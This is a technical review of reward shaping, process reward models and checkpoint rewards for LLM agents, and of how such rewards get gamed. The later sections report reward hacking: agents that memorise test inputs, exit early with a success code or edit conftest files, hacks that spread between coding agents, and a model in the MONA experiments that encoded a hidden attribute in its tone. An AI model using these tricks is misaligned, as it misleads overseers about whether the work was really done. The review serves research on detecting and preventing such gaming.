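The advantage of an action combines two estimates:

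A = λ × [r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − λ) × [G′ − V(s)].

Here V is the value critic's prediction, G′ is the discounted sum of the shaped rewards from this step to the end of the attempt, and λ sets the balance between them. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The left-hand bracket relies heavily on the value critic, which is inaccurate early in training. When the team used that bracket alone, the success rate first fell from 31% to about 25%, then rose to about 37% by the end of training.

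In ordinary shaping, the critic learns to predict the progress rewards, which cancels their guidance. MiRA prevents this by not training its value critic on them. In a controlled test, the success rate was 36.4% with separate critics, 32.8% when the value critic learned from shaped rewards, and 30.9% without progress rewards.

### Why the best policy can change

MiRA's progress reward resembles potential-based shaping, but Wang and colleagues state that policy invariance does not hold, for two reasons. The formula omits the γ in front of P(s′). The value critic also learns only from final outcomes, so the combined advantage is not the exact advantage for any single reward.

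Because γ is missing, the agent can gain a little reward by repeating a loop, as in the mug example. Suppose opening the right page raises the predicted progress from 0 to 0.25, and going back lowers it to 0 again. The agent earns 0.075 for opening the page and loses only 0.0675 for going back, after discounting, so it gains 0.0075 each time round.

This gain is too small to matter much. Repeating the loop forever is worth about 0.04, while completing a task on the eleventh action, the median length of an attempt, is worth 0.35 even without the progress rewards. The potential critic also takes the agent's past actions as input, so going back to the old page may not lower its prediction at all.

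A more serious problem is that, as with partial credit, a failed attempt keeps the potential it reached. Suppose a cautious policy always gets three quarters of the way and then fails, while a bold policy sometimes succeeds and otherwise makes no progress. Ignoring the discount, the cautious policy earns 0.75α per attempt, and the bold one earns 1 + α when it succeeds. With a weight α of 0.3, the cautious policy earns more on average if the bold one succeeds less than 17% of the time. With a weight of 0.8, the threshold is 33%.

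Eight months earlier, in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had made a stronger claim about the same formula. They wrote that the potential critic "does not bias the optimal policy away from true task completion" because the value critic is separate, though they conceded elsewhere in that version that practical methods like theirs relax the theorem's conditions. By November they listed the separate value critic among the reasons the guarantee fails. The later account is correct. The main result was the same in both versions, so the correction affects the explanation and not the measured gain.

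### How much the progress reward helped

The main comparison is with WebRL, an earlier method that trains web agents on final outcomes. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, both methods started from the same weights and had the same training budget. WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks from WebArena. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | WebRL | MiRA |
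|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, WebArena-Lite | 30.9 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 12B, all 812 WebArena tasks | 18.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama 8B, WebArena-Lite | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.2 |

The gain in the top row is about 13 tasks. Most of it probably comes from the subgoals, because MiRA without its potential critic reached only about 35%. Success rose from 43.3% to 56.7% on the GitLab site, but both methods scored 30.8% on the map site.

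The result for Llama is less convincing. The difference is 2.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of more than one point. WebRL also reported 42.4% for the same model in its own test setup, which is higher than MiRA's score here.

Training also changed how the agent failed. Getting stuck fell from about 33% after imitation training to about 21%, while stopping with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this rise partly to the model that judges final success, which often accepts an attempt that reaches the right page and doesn't check the agent's answer. Better subgoals wouldn't fix this problem, because it comes from the outcome reward.

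To choose the shaping weight, the team tried five values in a separate set of runs:

| Shaping weight α | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

At weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the scores are below the 30.9% the model achieved before any reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to the agent pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task when the progress reward is weighted heavily. The 33% threshold in the example above is consistent with this explanation, because at a weight of 0.8 a policy that reliably gets most of the way can earn more reward than one that succeeds about as often as this agent did at the start.

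The useful range is narrow, and the best weight may differ for other tasks or judges. The paper gives no error bars for the sweep, and repeated tests of a single WebRL model ranged from 37.6% to 40.0%, so the difference between the results at weights 0 and 0.1 is not meaningful. The team also ran the sweep on tasks from WebArena-Lite, which may slightly inflate the main result.

Subgoals can also help an agent without serving as rewards. In the March version, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare its progress with the list of subgoals before each action. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1% without any training. This method can't distort a reward, but the agent needed about 17 seconds for each step. A MiRA agent doesn't use the subgoals after training, and it processes about as much text per task as one trained with WebRL.

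### Learning scores from how attempts end

A PRM for agents can do without written subgoals if it learns from the results of past attempts. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, calls his version AgentPRM. Training repeats three stages:

1. The agent makes 10,000 attempts at its training tasks.
2. For each action in each state, a program averages the discounted final rewards of all attempts that took that action there. A PRM learns to predict these averages.
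3. The agent trains to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, while staying close to its previous policy.

These averages are Monte Carlo labels, like those used in mathematics, but they come from complete attempts, so nobody has to restart the environment from the middle. However, the state includes everything that has happened so far, so few attempts share a state after the first few actions. Most later actions get a label based on a single attempt, so a good action gets a label of 0 if that attempt fails.

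AgentPRM uses these estimates to compare different actions in the same state, where the action with the highest estimated chance of success also improves that chance the most. It never adds up the estimates over an attempt; such a total could favour the wrong route.

The agent was a 3-billion-parameter model, tested on ALFWorld games unlike those in its training set. Its success rate rose from 64.9% before training to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after one, two and three rounds of training. Having the PRM choose among 16 possible actions at each turn raised the third-round rate to 91.0%. When half of the situations the agent practised in came from a stronger agent's attempts, its success rate after the first round was 82% instead of 73.9%, with the same PRM.

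The agent also learned to exploit the PRM, as models trained on mathematical step scores have done. In one run, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 updates, while the PRM's score kept rising. Choudhury then trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent began to exploit one of them, but all their scores kept rising too. He could see the success rate fall only because ALFWorld reports whether each attempt succeeded. If a model also judged the final result, the same decline could go unnoticed.

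For tasks without any outcome reward, he proposes InversePRM, which learns from demonstrations. The PRM learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own, using the difference

Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′),

where Q is the PRM's score and a′ is the action the agent would take next. This difference is the reward that the scores imply for a single step. Training pushes it up for the expert's steps and down for the agent's.

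With 10,000 demonstrations from an expert that succeeded 91.0% of the time, InversePRM reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. Imitating the same demonstrations gave 63.4%. The gain probably comes from practice, since an imitator never learns how to recover from its own mistakes. InversePRM scores a step by whether an expert might have taken it rather than whether it helped, so an equally good step that the expert never takes gets a low score.

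Two related systems use more structured scores. A different AgentPRM, by Xi and colleagues (2025), scores both "promise", the likelihood of eventual success, and "progress", the advance from one step to the next. Web-Shepherd, by Chae and colleagues (2025), checks a web agent's steps against a checklist of subgoals. Wang and colleagues describe both mainly as ways to guide or monitor an agent while it works. In that use, a scoring error can spoil one attempt but doesn't change the agent's weights. They argue that learned PRMs are slow to run and easy to over-optimise, and they present MiRA's explicit subgoals as more reliable. But MiRA's reward also comes from a learned model, trained on another model's judgments, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

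### Learning from which attempt went better

In some tasks, a judge can pick the better of two attempts but can't identify the steps that made the difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, turn such comparisons into step rewards. As in PRIME, the reward model is a language model, and the reward depends on how much more probable it makes the agent's output than a second model does. Here the second model is the previous policy, and each reward covers a whole action instead of a single token. The method needs only comparisons, whereas PRIME needs answers marked right or wrong.

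Training raises the total reward of the better attempt in each pair and lowers that of the worse one, so actions typical of better attempts end up with higher rewards. The reward model keeps learning from the agent's latest attempts, as PRIME's does.

The training program computes an advantage for the whole attempt from its outcome and another for each action from its step reward, then adds them. The success rates below are percentages for 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over three runs. VisualSokoban is the box-pushing puzzle with images.

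| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only (RLOO) | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Online step rewards | 86.5 | 91.7 |

RLOO is similar to GRPO and uses the average of the other attempts as its baseline. The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about three to four points for these methods. The result on VisualSokoban is clearer. The figures are the best validation scores from each run, so they are all somewhat optimistic.

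SOTOPIA is the most relevant test for tasks that no program can check. The agent plays a character with a private goal in a conversation, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores how well it achieved that goal from 0 to 10. Step rewards raised the score by up to 0.14 points when the agent talked to a copy of itself and 0.48 points when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but the larger one, from 6.68 with GRPO to 7.16 with step rewards, is an improvement of about 7%. The gain of 0.14 is about the size of the variation between runs, so only the larger gain is good evidence that the method helps in open-ended conversation.

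Liu and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly trained reward model, the step rewards in an attempt add up to the quality score that explains the judge's preferences, plus a constant. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero would instead give good and bad attempts the same total. So although they describe their step rewards as potential-based shaping that preserves the best policies, the best policy stays the same only if the judge's preferences match the task. The training program also rescales the step rewards and credits each action only with its own reward, and the theorem covers neither change.

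### What each judgment costs and how it can fail

These methods differ in how much work each step requires and in the mistakes they are likely to make.

| Source | Basis of the judgment | Extra work for each step | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | Fixed rules | A text comparison, plus the agent's own written reflection | Missing useless actions that vary |
| Kwok and colleagues | A general model's opinion | A model call for each criterion and each repeat | Preferring a failed attempt that looks careful |
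| Wang and colleagues (MiRA) | Gemini's subgoals and checks | A check by Gemini and predictions from two critics, in training only | Giving no credit for an unexpected route |
| Choudhury | Results of past attempts | One pass through a 3-billion-parameter PRM | Overrating actions unlike those in its data |
| Liu and colleagues | Comparisons of whole attempts | One pass each through the reward model and the old policy | Rewarding habits that accompany success but don't cause it |

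Learned models move much of the work from scoring each step to preparation. Scoring one action with a small PRM takes little computation, but Choudhury needed 10,000 fresh attempts for each round of labels. That is practical in a text game, but on real websites or in slow software environments, the attempts could take more resources than the judging. A general judge needs no such preparation, but its calls require more computation with longer attempts and with every repeat. A full MiRA run took about 580 GPU-hours, or three days on eight GPUs, plus the computation for Gemini's check at every step.

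It is hard to say whether program-checked checkpoints or a PRM would train a better agent, because these experiments differ in their models, tasks and budgets. WebShop allows a rough comparison, because both BEACON, which detects milestones with a program, and the learned online step rewards were compared with GiGPO there. BEACON beat GiGPO by 10.6 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the learned rewards beat it by 2.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. But GiGPO reached 84.1% with the larger model and 65.0% with the smaller one, so the learned rewards had much less room to improve.

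Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing learned rewards with programmed ones on equal terms. In VisualSokoban, they replaced their learned step rewards with the game's own and kept the rest of the method. The agent solved 87.5% of the puzzles with the game's rewards, 93.0% with the learned ones and 85.9% with the final reward alone. This was a single run, and the paper describes the game's rewards as step penalties. A penalty for each move encourages short solutions but doesn't indicate which boxes are in place. The experiment shows that learned rewards can beat a crude programmed signal, but it did not test them against well-chosen checkpoints.

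## How do checkpoint rewards distort the task, and what limits the damage?

An added reward distorts a task when the agent can earn more of it by doing something other than the task. The agent may collect one reward repeatedly, settle for partial success, keep to the only route that the checks cover, or pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. These failures have different causes, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

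### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal but was not penalised for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap earned a net reward because half of it took the agent towards the goal.

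Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal with a reward of 100. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = +1, so without a discount or a time limit the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating this and never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no added reward. This potential-based fix also stops the agent from picking up and dropping the mug.

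OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish first, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

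DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat race result to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That is fair if finishing the race is the task's own reward. But the game did not directly reward progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect it. Potential-based shaping preserves the objective set by the task's existing reward, so the designers would first have needed to add a reward for finishing.

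### Settling for nine checks out of ten

Suppose a program makes ten checks, pays 0.1 once for each, and the tenth passes only if the task is finished. Policy A always passes nine checks and never finishes. Policy B takes a riskier approach that finishes 40% of the time and otherwise passes five checks. Their average rewards are

A: 0.9

B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Partial credit therefore prefers the policy that never does the job, although no reward is paid twice and every check is accurate. An extra bonus b for finishing raises B's average to 0.7 + 0.4b, which exceeds 0.9 only if b is above 0.5. If B finishes with probability p, the bonus has to exceed 0.4/p − 0.5:

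| How often B finishes | Bonus needed to prefer B |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 0 |
| 40% | More than 0.5 |
| 10% | More than 3.5 |
| 1% | More than 39.5 |

With GRPO, even a huge bonus may not be enough, because the method rescales rewards within each group. Suppose B finishes 1% of the time, and a group of eight attempts has four from each policy. In 96% of groups no attempt finishes, so A's attempts get an advantage of +1 and B's get −1. In nearly all the other groups, a single attempt finishes and gets at most +2.65, whatever the size of the bonus. B's attempts average about −0.95, so training moves the model towards A.

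Experiments rarely isolate this failure, because an agent that passes nine checks and fails the tenth may simply be unable to pass it. The closest documented case is MiRA, whose success rate fell below its starting level when Wang and colleagues gave the progress reward a large weight.

The results for T1 give no sign that the agent settled for completing part of each task, although its reward has no bonus for finishing and could have encouraged this. Yang and colleagues report that the average training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36. The share of benchmark tasks that T1 completed kept rising during that plateau. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent passing different assertions rather than more of them. This is not proof, because the two measures come from different tasks.

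### Keeping to the expected route

Checks can also penalise an agent for solving the task in an unexpected way. Suppose three of the ten checks test steps that only one route needs. An agent that always finishes by another route earns 0.7. An agent that takes the expected route, finishes half the time and otherwise passes five checks earns 0.75 on average, so the less reliable agent scores higher.

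When Yang and colleagues audited T1's tasks, they looked for a related problem they call a hidden requirement, in which the verifier enforces a condition that the instructions never mention. The agent loses reward for failing to meet it, even though it could not have known about it. The leftover compiled file in the Python-and-C task is one example, and MiRA's unnecessary subgoal of searching Wikipedia can have a similar effect.

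### Passing tests without solving the task

Software tests are the most common checks for coding agents, but an agent can pass them without writing software that works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 30 large programming tasks. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser (a program that reads structured text) to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

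Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which tests features one at a time. For a database, these tests might join two tables, group rows or filter results. The second set stays hidden and combines the same features, as in a query that does all three. The visible tests are thus much like subgoal checkpoints, and the hidden ones come closer to the task itself. The measure is the gap

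Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. With Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the pass rate on hidden tests was on average 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on visible ones, depending on how the outer program chose which version of the code to improve. This gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

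The most blatant case was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table and returned memorised results, instead of translating any valid program. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but did not share information as the specification required. Further rounds of improvement did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove reward hacking, since an honest attempt with a bug can have the same result. In Zhao and colleagues' results, weaker models had larger gaps, which incompetence would also produce. The gap therefore measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of the work, and an unknown part of it comes from deliberate cheating.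 The agents also revised their code against the tests but were not trained to pass them. The experiment shows that passing feature tests is a poor substitute for finishing a large program, which would be just as true if those tests supplied a training reward.

*Countdown-Code* uses a stricter measure. For each problem, the model sees at most three tests, and a monitor compares its solution with the visible and hidden tests. The hacking rate is the share of confirmed cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests. If failing solutions were included, a model that failed everything would appear never to cheat.

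Other shortcuts are harder to classify. In one example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent repairing Carbon, a date library, added a special condition because one visible test used an unusual setting. The patch might be a sensible repair or might work only in that test. The paper also lists agents that think about how the grader works, or which hidden tests to expect, while deciding on their final patch.

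### Does the habit spread?

An agent that learns to game one set of tests may also game others. *Countdown-Code* examines whether cheating learned in a controlled environment carries over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and compares the rates of cheating at three stages of training.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how reward hacking spreads from one coding agent to another. In one cheat, the submitted program stops early with the exit code that signals success. In the other, the agent writes a configuration file called conftest, which the testing software loads automatically and which can change the results. Researchers inspected 400 submissions that an automatic rule had labelled as cheats in the agent-to-agent experiments, and confirmed all of them. Probably fewer than 1% of the submissions the rule labels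 as cheats are therefore mislabelled. The counts of cheating are trustworthy, but attributing one agent's cheating to another's influence also requires a comparison with agents that saw no cheat.

The spread of a reward hack to new tasks or agents is a narrower change than a general decline in honesty. For example, a higher hacking rate on programming problems would not show that a model had started to lie to its users.

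### Matching safeguards to causes

The table lists the main safeguards. Several of them protect the best policy in theory but make learning harder in practice.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for each checkpoint once | Repetition | Simple theory | The program must remember past payments |
| Potential-based form | Repetition, partial success, a single route | Proof, with mixed experiments | No signal for methods that score whole attempts |
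| Dominant reward for finishing | Partial success | Arithmetic | The right size depends on the success rate |
| Pay only if the final result is right | Partial success | True by construction, one small experiment | Nothing to learn from before the first success |
| Fade the added reward to zero | Repetition, partial success, a single route | Theory and small experiments | The agent may lose what it learned |
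| Hidden or tamper-proof checks | Passing a check without the work | Mostly practice | Extra tests and a separate grading step |
| Audit the tasks | A single route, passing a check without the work | Practice | Judging, repairing and discarding tasks |
| Reward each step only for immediate approval | Cheats that need several steps | Theory and small experiments | Missing good plans that the approver does not foresee |

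### Safeguards in the reward formula

Rewarding each checkpoint only once would have stopped the boat from circling, since the three targets would have given no reward after the first lap. This change would not affect the choice between policies A and B. An agent can also keep the reward after undoing the subgoal, or prolong its attempt to pass a few more checks, as happened in some of the 27-billion-parameter runs that preceded T1.

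The potential-based form corrects the distortion most completely. In the ten-check example, it subtracts 0.9 from policy A's reward at the end, leaving A with 0 and B with 0.4. It also removes any net gain from gaming an intermediate check, but not the final one. However, whole-trajectory methods such as GRPO then get no information from the checkpoints, as explained in the section on shaping.

There is another problem if a program pays arbitrary bonuses and takes them all back on the last step. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent hardly ever scores by chance. The bonuses rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. If the bonuses have a discounted total of U, the repayment on the last of N steps is

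−U / γ^(N−1).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the final deduction is about 23,000 times U. Agents trained this way never scored a point, although Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. A potential with a fixed range prevents this growth because the final deduction can never exceed the largest potential. Setting γ to 1, as most language model training does, also prevents it.

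A reward for finishing can outweigh the checkpoint rewards and still keep their signal. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier reward of this kind, which pays 1 for a finished task and otherwise 0.4 times the share of assertions passed. In the ten-check example, A then earns 0.36, less than B's 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52.

The 0.4 cap also means that a policy's average reward can exceed its completion rate by at most 0.4, so the policy with the highest average reward has a completion rate at most 40 percentage points below the best policy's. A cap of 0.05 would reduce that limit to five points. Lowering the cap does less to limit distortion during training, because in a GRPO group where every attempt fails, the rescaling turns even small differences in checkpoint reward into full-size advantages.

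H²R's hard gate rewards progress only when the final result is right, which removes A's reward completely. This suits an agent that already succeeds sometimes and needs to learn which successes are better, but it gives no reward for progress to an agent that never succeeds.

### Fading the added reward out

A designer could instead use checkpoint rewards early in training and then withdraw them. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, call their version policy-invariant explicit shaping. The agent learns two values for each action: Q, the expected return under the task's own reward, and D, the expected return under the added reward. It usually picks the action with the highest value of

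Q(s, a) + ξ × D(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 in equal steps over C episodes. After that, only the task's own reward affects its choices, so the added reward can be anything the designer likes. The guarantee assumes that the agent still has enough time and exploration to find the best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a four-square grid with deliberately bad advice, giving the agent an extra reward for moving away from the goal. It still learned the shortest route. With good advice, the method sped up learning on a larger grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. However, the researchers chose C to suit the advice. In the four-square grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way.

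An earlier method was published with a proof that it could turn any advice into a potential without changing the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that bad advice could permanently mislead the agent. A corrected version had a valid guarantee, but agents learned more slowly with it, even when the advice was good.

Fading worked poorly in Montezuma's Revenge, where Forbes and colleagues reduced the exploration bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The ten-check example suggests why this can happen. If the agent has settled on policy A when the checkpoint rewards disappear, every attempt earns 0, and the agent again has only the sparse reward to learn from. Fading works only if the agent has started completing the task before the added reward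 reaches zero.

Forbes and colleagues' method keeps the bonus but corrects it when it would change which actions look better than the policy's average. The best version introduced these corrections gradually and scored higher than training with unmodified bonuses. The method's guarantee requires accurate predictions of the task's own reward, which are hard to get before the agent first succeeds.

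### Protecting the checks

None of these formulas helps if the final check accepts bad work. The simplest protection is to keep the agent from changing the tests used for grading. During its evaluation, *FrogNano* (2026), a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, can edit any file and run any command. Before grading, a program discards the agent's changes to the files used by the hidden tests and installs clean copies, so weakening those tests doesn't improve the agent's score.

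FrogNano's agent can still cheat because it has network access. It could look up the published repair instead of writing one, and the clean tests would accept it. The researchers count that as reward hacking too. T1 has less protection, because its verifier runs on a machine the agent controls and nothing detects tampering during the run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest read-only test files and checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed), both of which add little overhead.

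Good hidden tests take more work to write because they should check only what the instructions require. Otherwise, they impose requirements the agent was never given. Zhao and colleagues therefore supplied, for every task, a reference program that passes both sets of tests, which shows that the tests are at least consistent with each other. An agent also cannot use a hidden test to find its mistakes. If hidden tests supply the training reward, the agent can gradually learn what tends to pass, so a separate set is still needed to measure progress.

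Auditing removes bad tasks before training begins. For T1, a language model rejected any task with a hidden requirement, leaked tests, a shortcut to the solution, or a verifier too weak to confirm that the goal was met.

After the same amount of training, the audit's benefit to ordinary performance was too small to detect. Yang and colleagues also trained on 37,484 unaudited tasks from the same source. After 70 steps, that run scored 59.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the audited run scored 61.8%, a difference of about two tasks out of 89. On a second benchmark of longer tasks, the scores were 25.4 and 25.5. An audit may still prevent cheating that neither benchmark measures.

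### Rewarding only what an overseer approves of now

Some cheats take more than one step. An agent might first weaken a test and later exploit it, although each action looks harmless by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such plans by changing what each step can earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the agent chooses the action that maximises

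immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate, when the agent acts, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer recognises each step as a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but did not check whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on separate, better tests. Under MONA, with the same judge, the model earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Easy tests no longer increased the reward for the test-writing step, because the reward for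 passing them counted only toward the next step, writing the code.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English applicant with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

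In the third experiment, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 30, the honest solution earns 0.90 and the cheat earns 1.70. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera earns −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it, but no credit for the second box's reward.

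Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA does not prevent cheats that take one step. In the first experiment, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, much like the compiler that memorised its inputs.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. The loan model went back to hiding nationality when the approval was calculated by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. Monte Carlo step labels use the same kind of calculation, so a PRM trained on them would probably not give this protection. Labels from people or a judge could, if whoever assesses the step doesn't see its consequences.

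MONA's main drawback is that the agent cannot learn plans better than the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert Go players first took for a mistake. They do not recommend MONA for systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring more useful. Their tests with language models had only two steps, and in the programming test they told the model that it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. These tests demonstrate the mechanism well, but they provide little evidence of how large the drawback would be in a task of a hundred steps.

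### Is a program's check safer than a learned score?

In principle, a substitute reward can fail whether it comes from a program or a PRM. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if the substitute ranks some policies differently from the true reward, and neither reward is constant, then some change of policy raises the substitute while lowering the true reward. The theorem considers every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random. In practice, the damage depends on how easily training finds such a change and whether anyone notices.

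A PRM's score can be wildly wrong on inputs unlike its training data, which is how "Thank you." came to score higher than a real solution. Program checks are less prone to this error, since an empty reply normally fails a software test. Several runs that used only a PRM collapsed within a few hundred updates, whereas T1 was still improving after 110 steps of training on program checks. The models and tasks differed too much for a fair comparison, but it is plausible that program checks make training more stable. People can also read a faulty check, fix it and rescore old attempts, while retraining a PRM may introduce new errors.

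The second point favours programs less, because a program fails wherever its tests don't cover the agent's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this gap grows quickly with task size. Many teams also measure success with the same kind of test that supplies the reward, so cheating looks like progress. When Choudhury's agent began to exploit its PRM, the problem was visible because ALFWorld reports success separately. A coding agent that memorised its tests would go undetected unless someone had withheld other tests from it.
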